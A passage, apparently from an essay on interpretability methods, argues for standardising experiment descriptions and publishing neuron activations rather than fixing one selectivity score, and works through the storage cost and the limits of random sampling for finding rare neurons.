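A standard could also entrench a poor measure. Zhou and colleagues gave no reason for the 0.75 precision cut-off, as Martin points out, yet later researchers kept using it as the test for an object detector. If everyone had adopted maximum informedness in 2020, they would have inherited its insensitivity to rare classes and its ceiling at perfect separation. Standardising the description of the experiment is safer than standardising the score. Publishing the activations is safer still, because others can then apply a better measure to old results.

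Publishing every activation is impractical for large models. At four bytes per number, the responses of AlexNet's 4,096 fc7 units to 721,536 images take up about 12 gigabytes, but the responses of two million neurons to a billion tokens would take up 8 million gigabytes. One score for each of those neurons would take up 8 megabytes, so file size is no reason to leave out the distribution of scores.

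Researchers can compute baselines and plot responses from a random sample of neurons. With a sample of 1,000, the estimated share above a cut-off will usually be within about 3 percentage points of the true share. A sample is much less useful for finding rare neurons. If only one neuron in two million is localist, a sample of 1,000 has a 0.05 percent chance of including it, so showing that a model has no such neurons requires scoring all of them.
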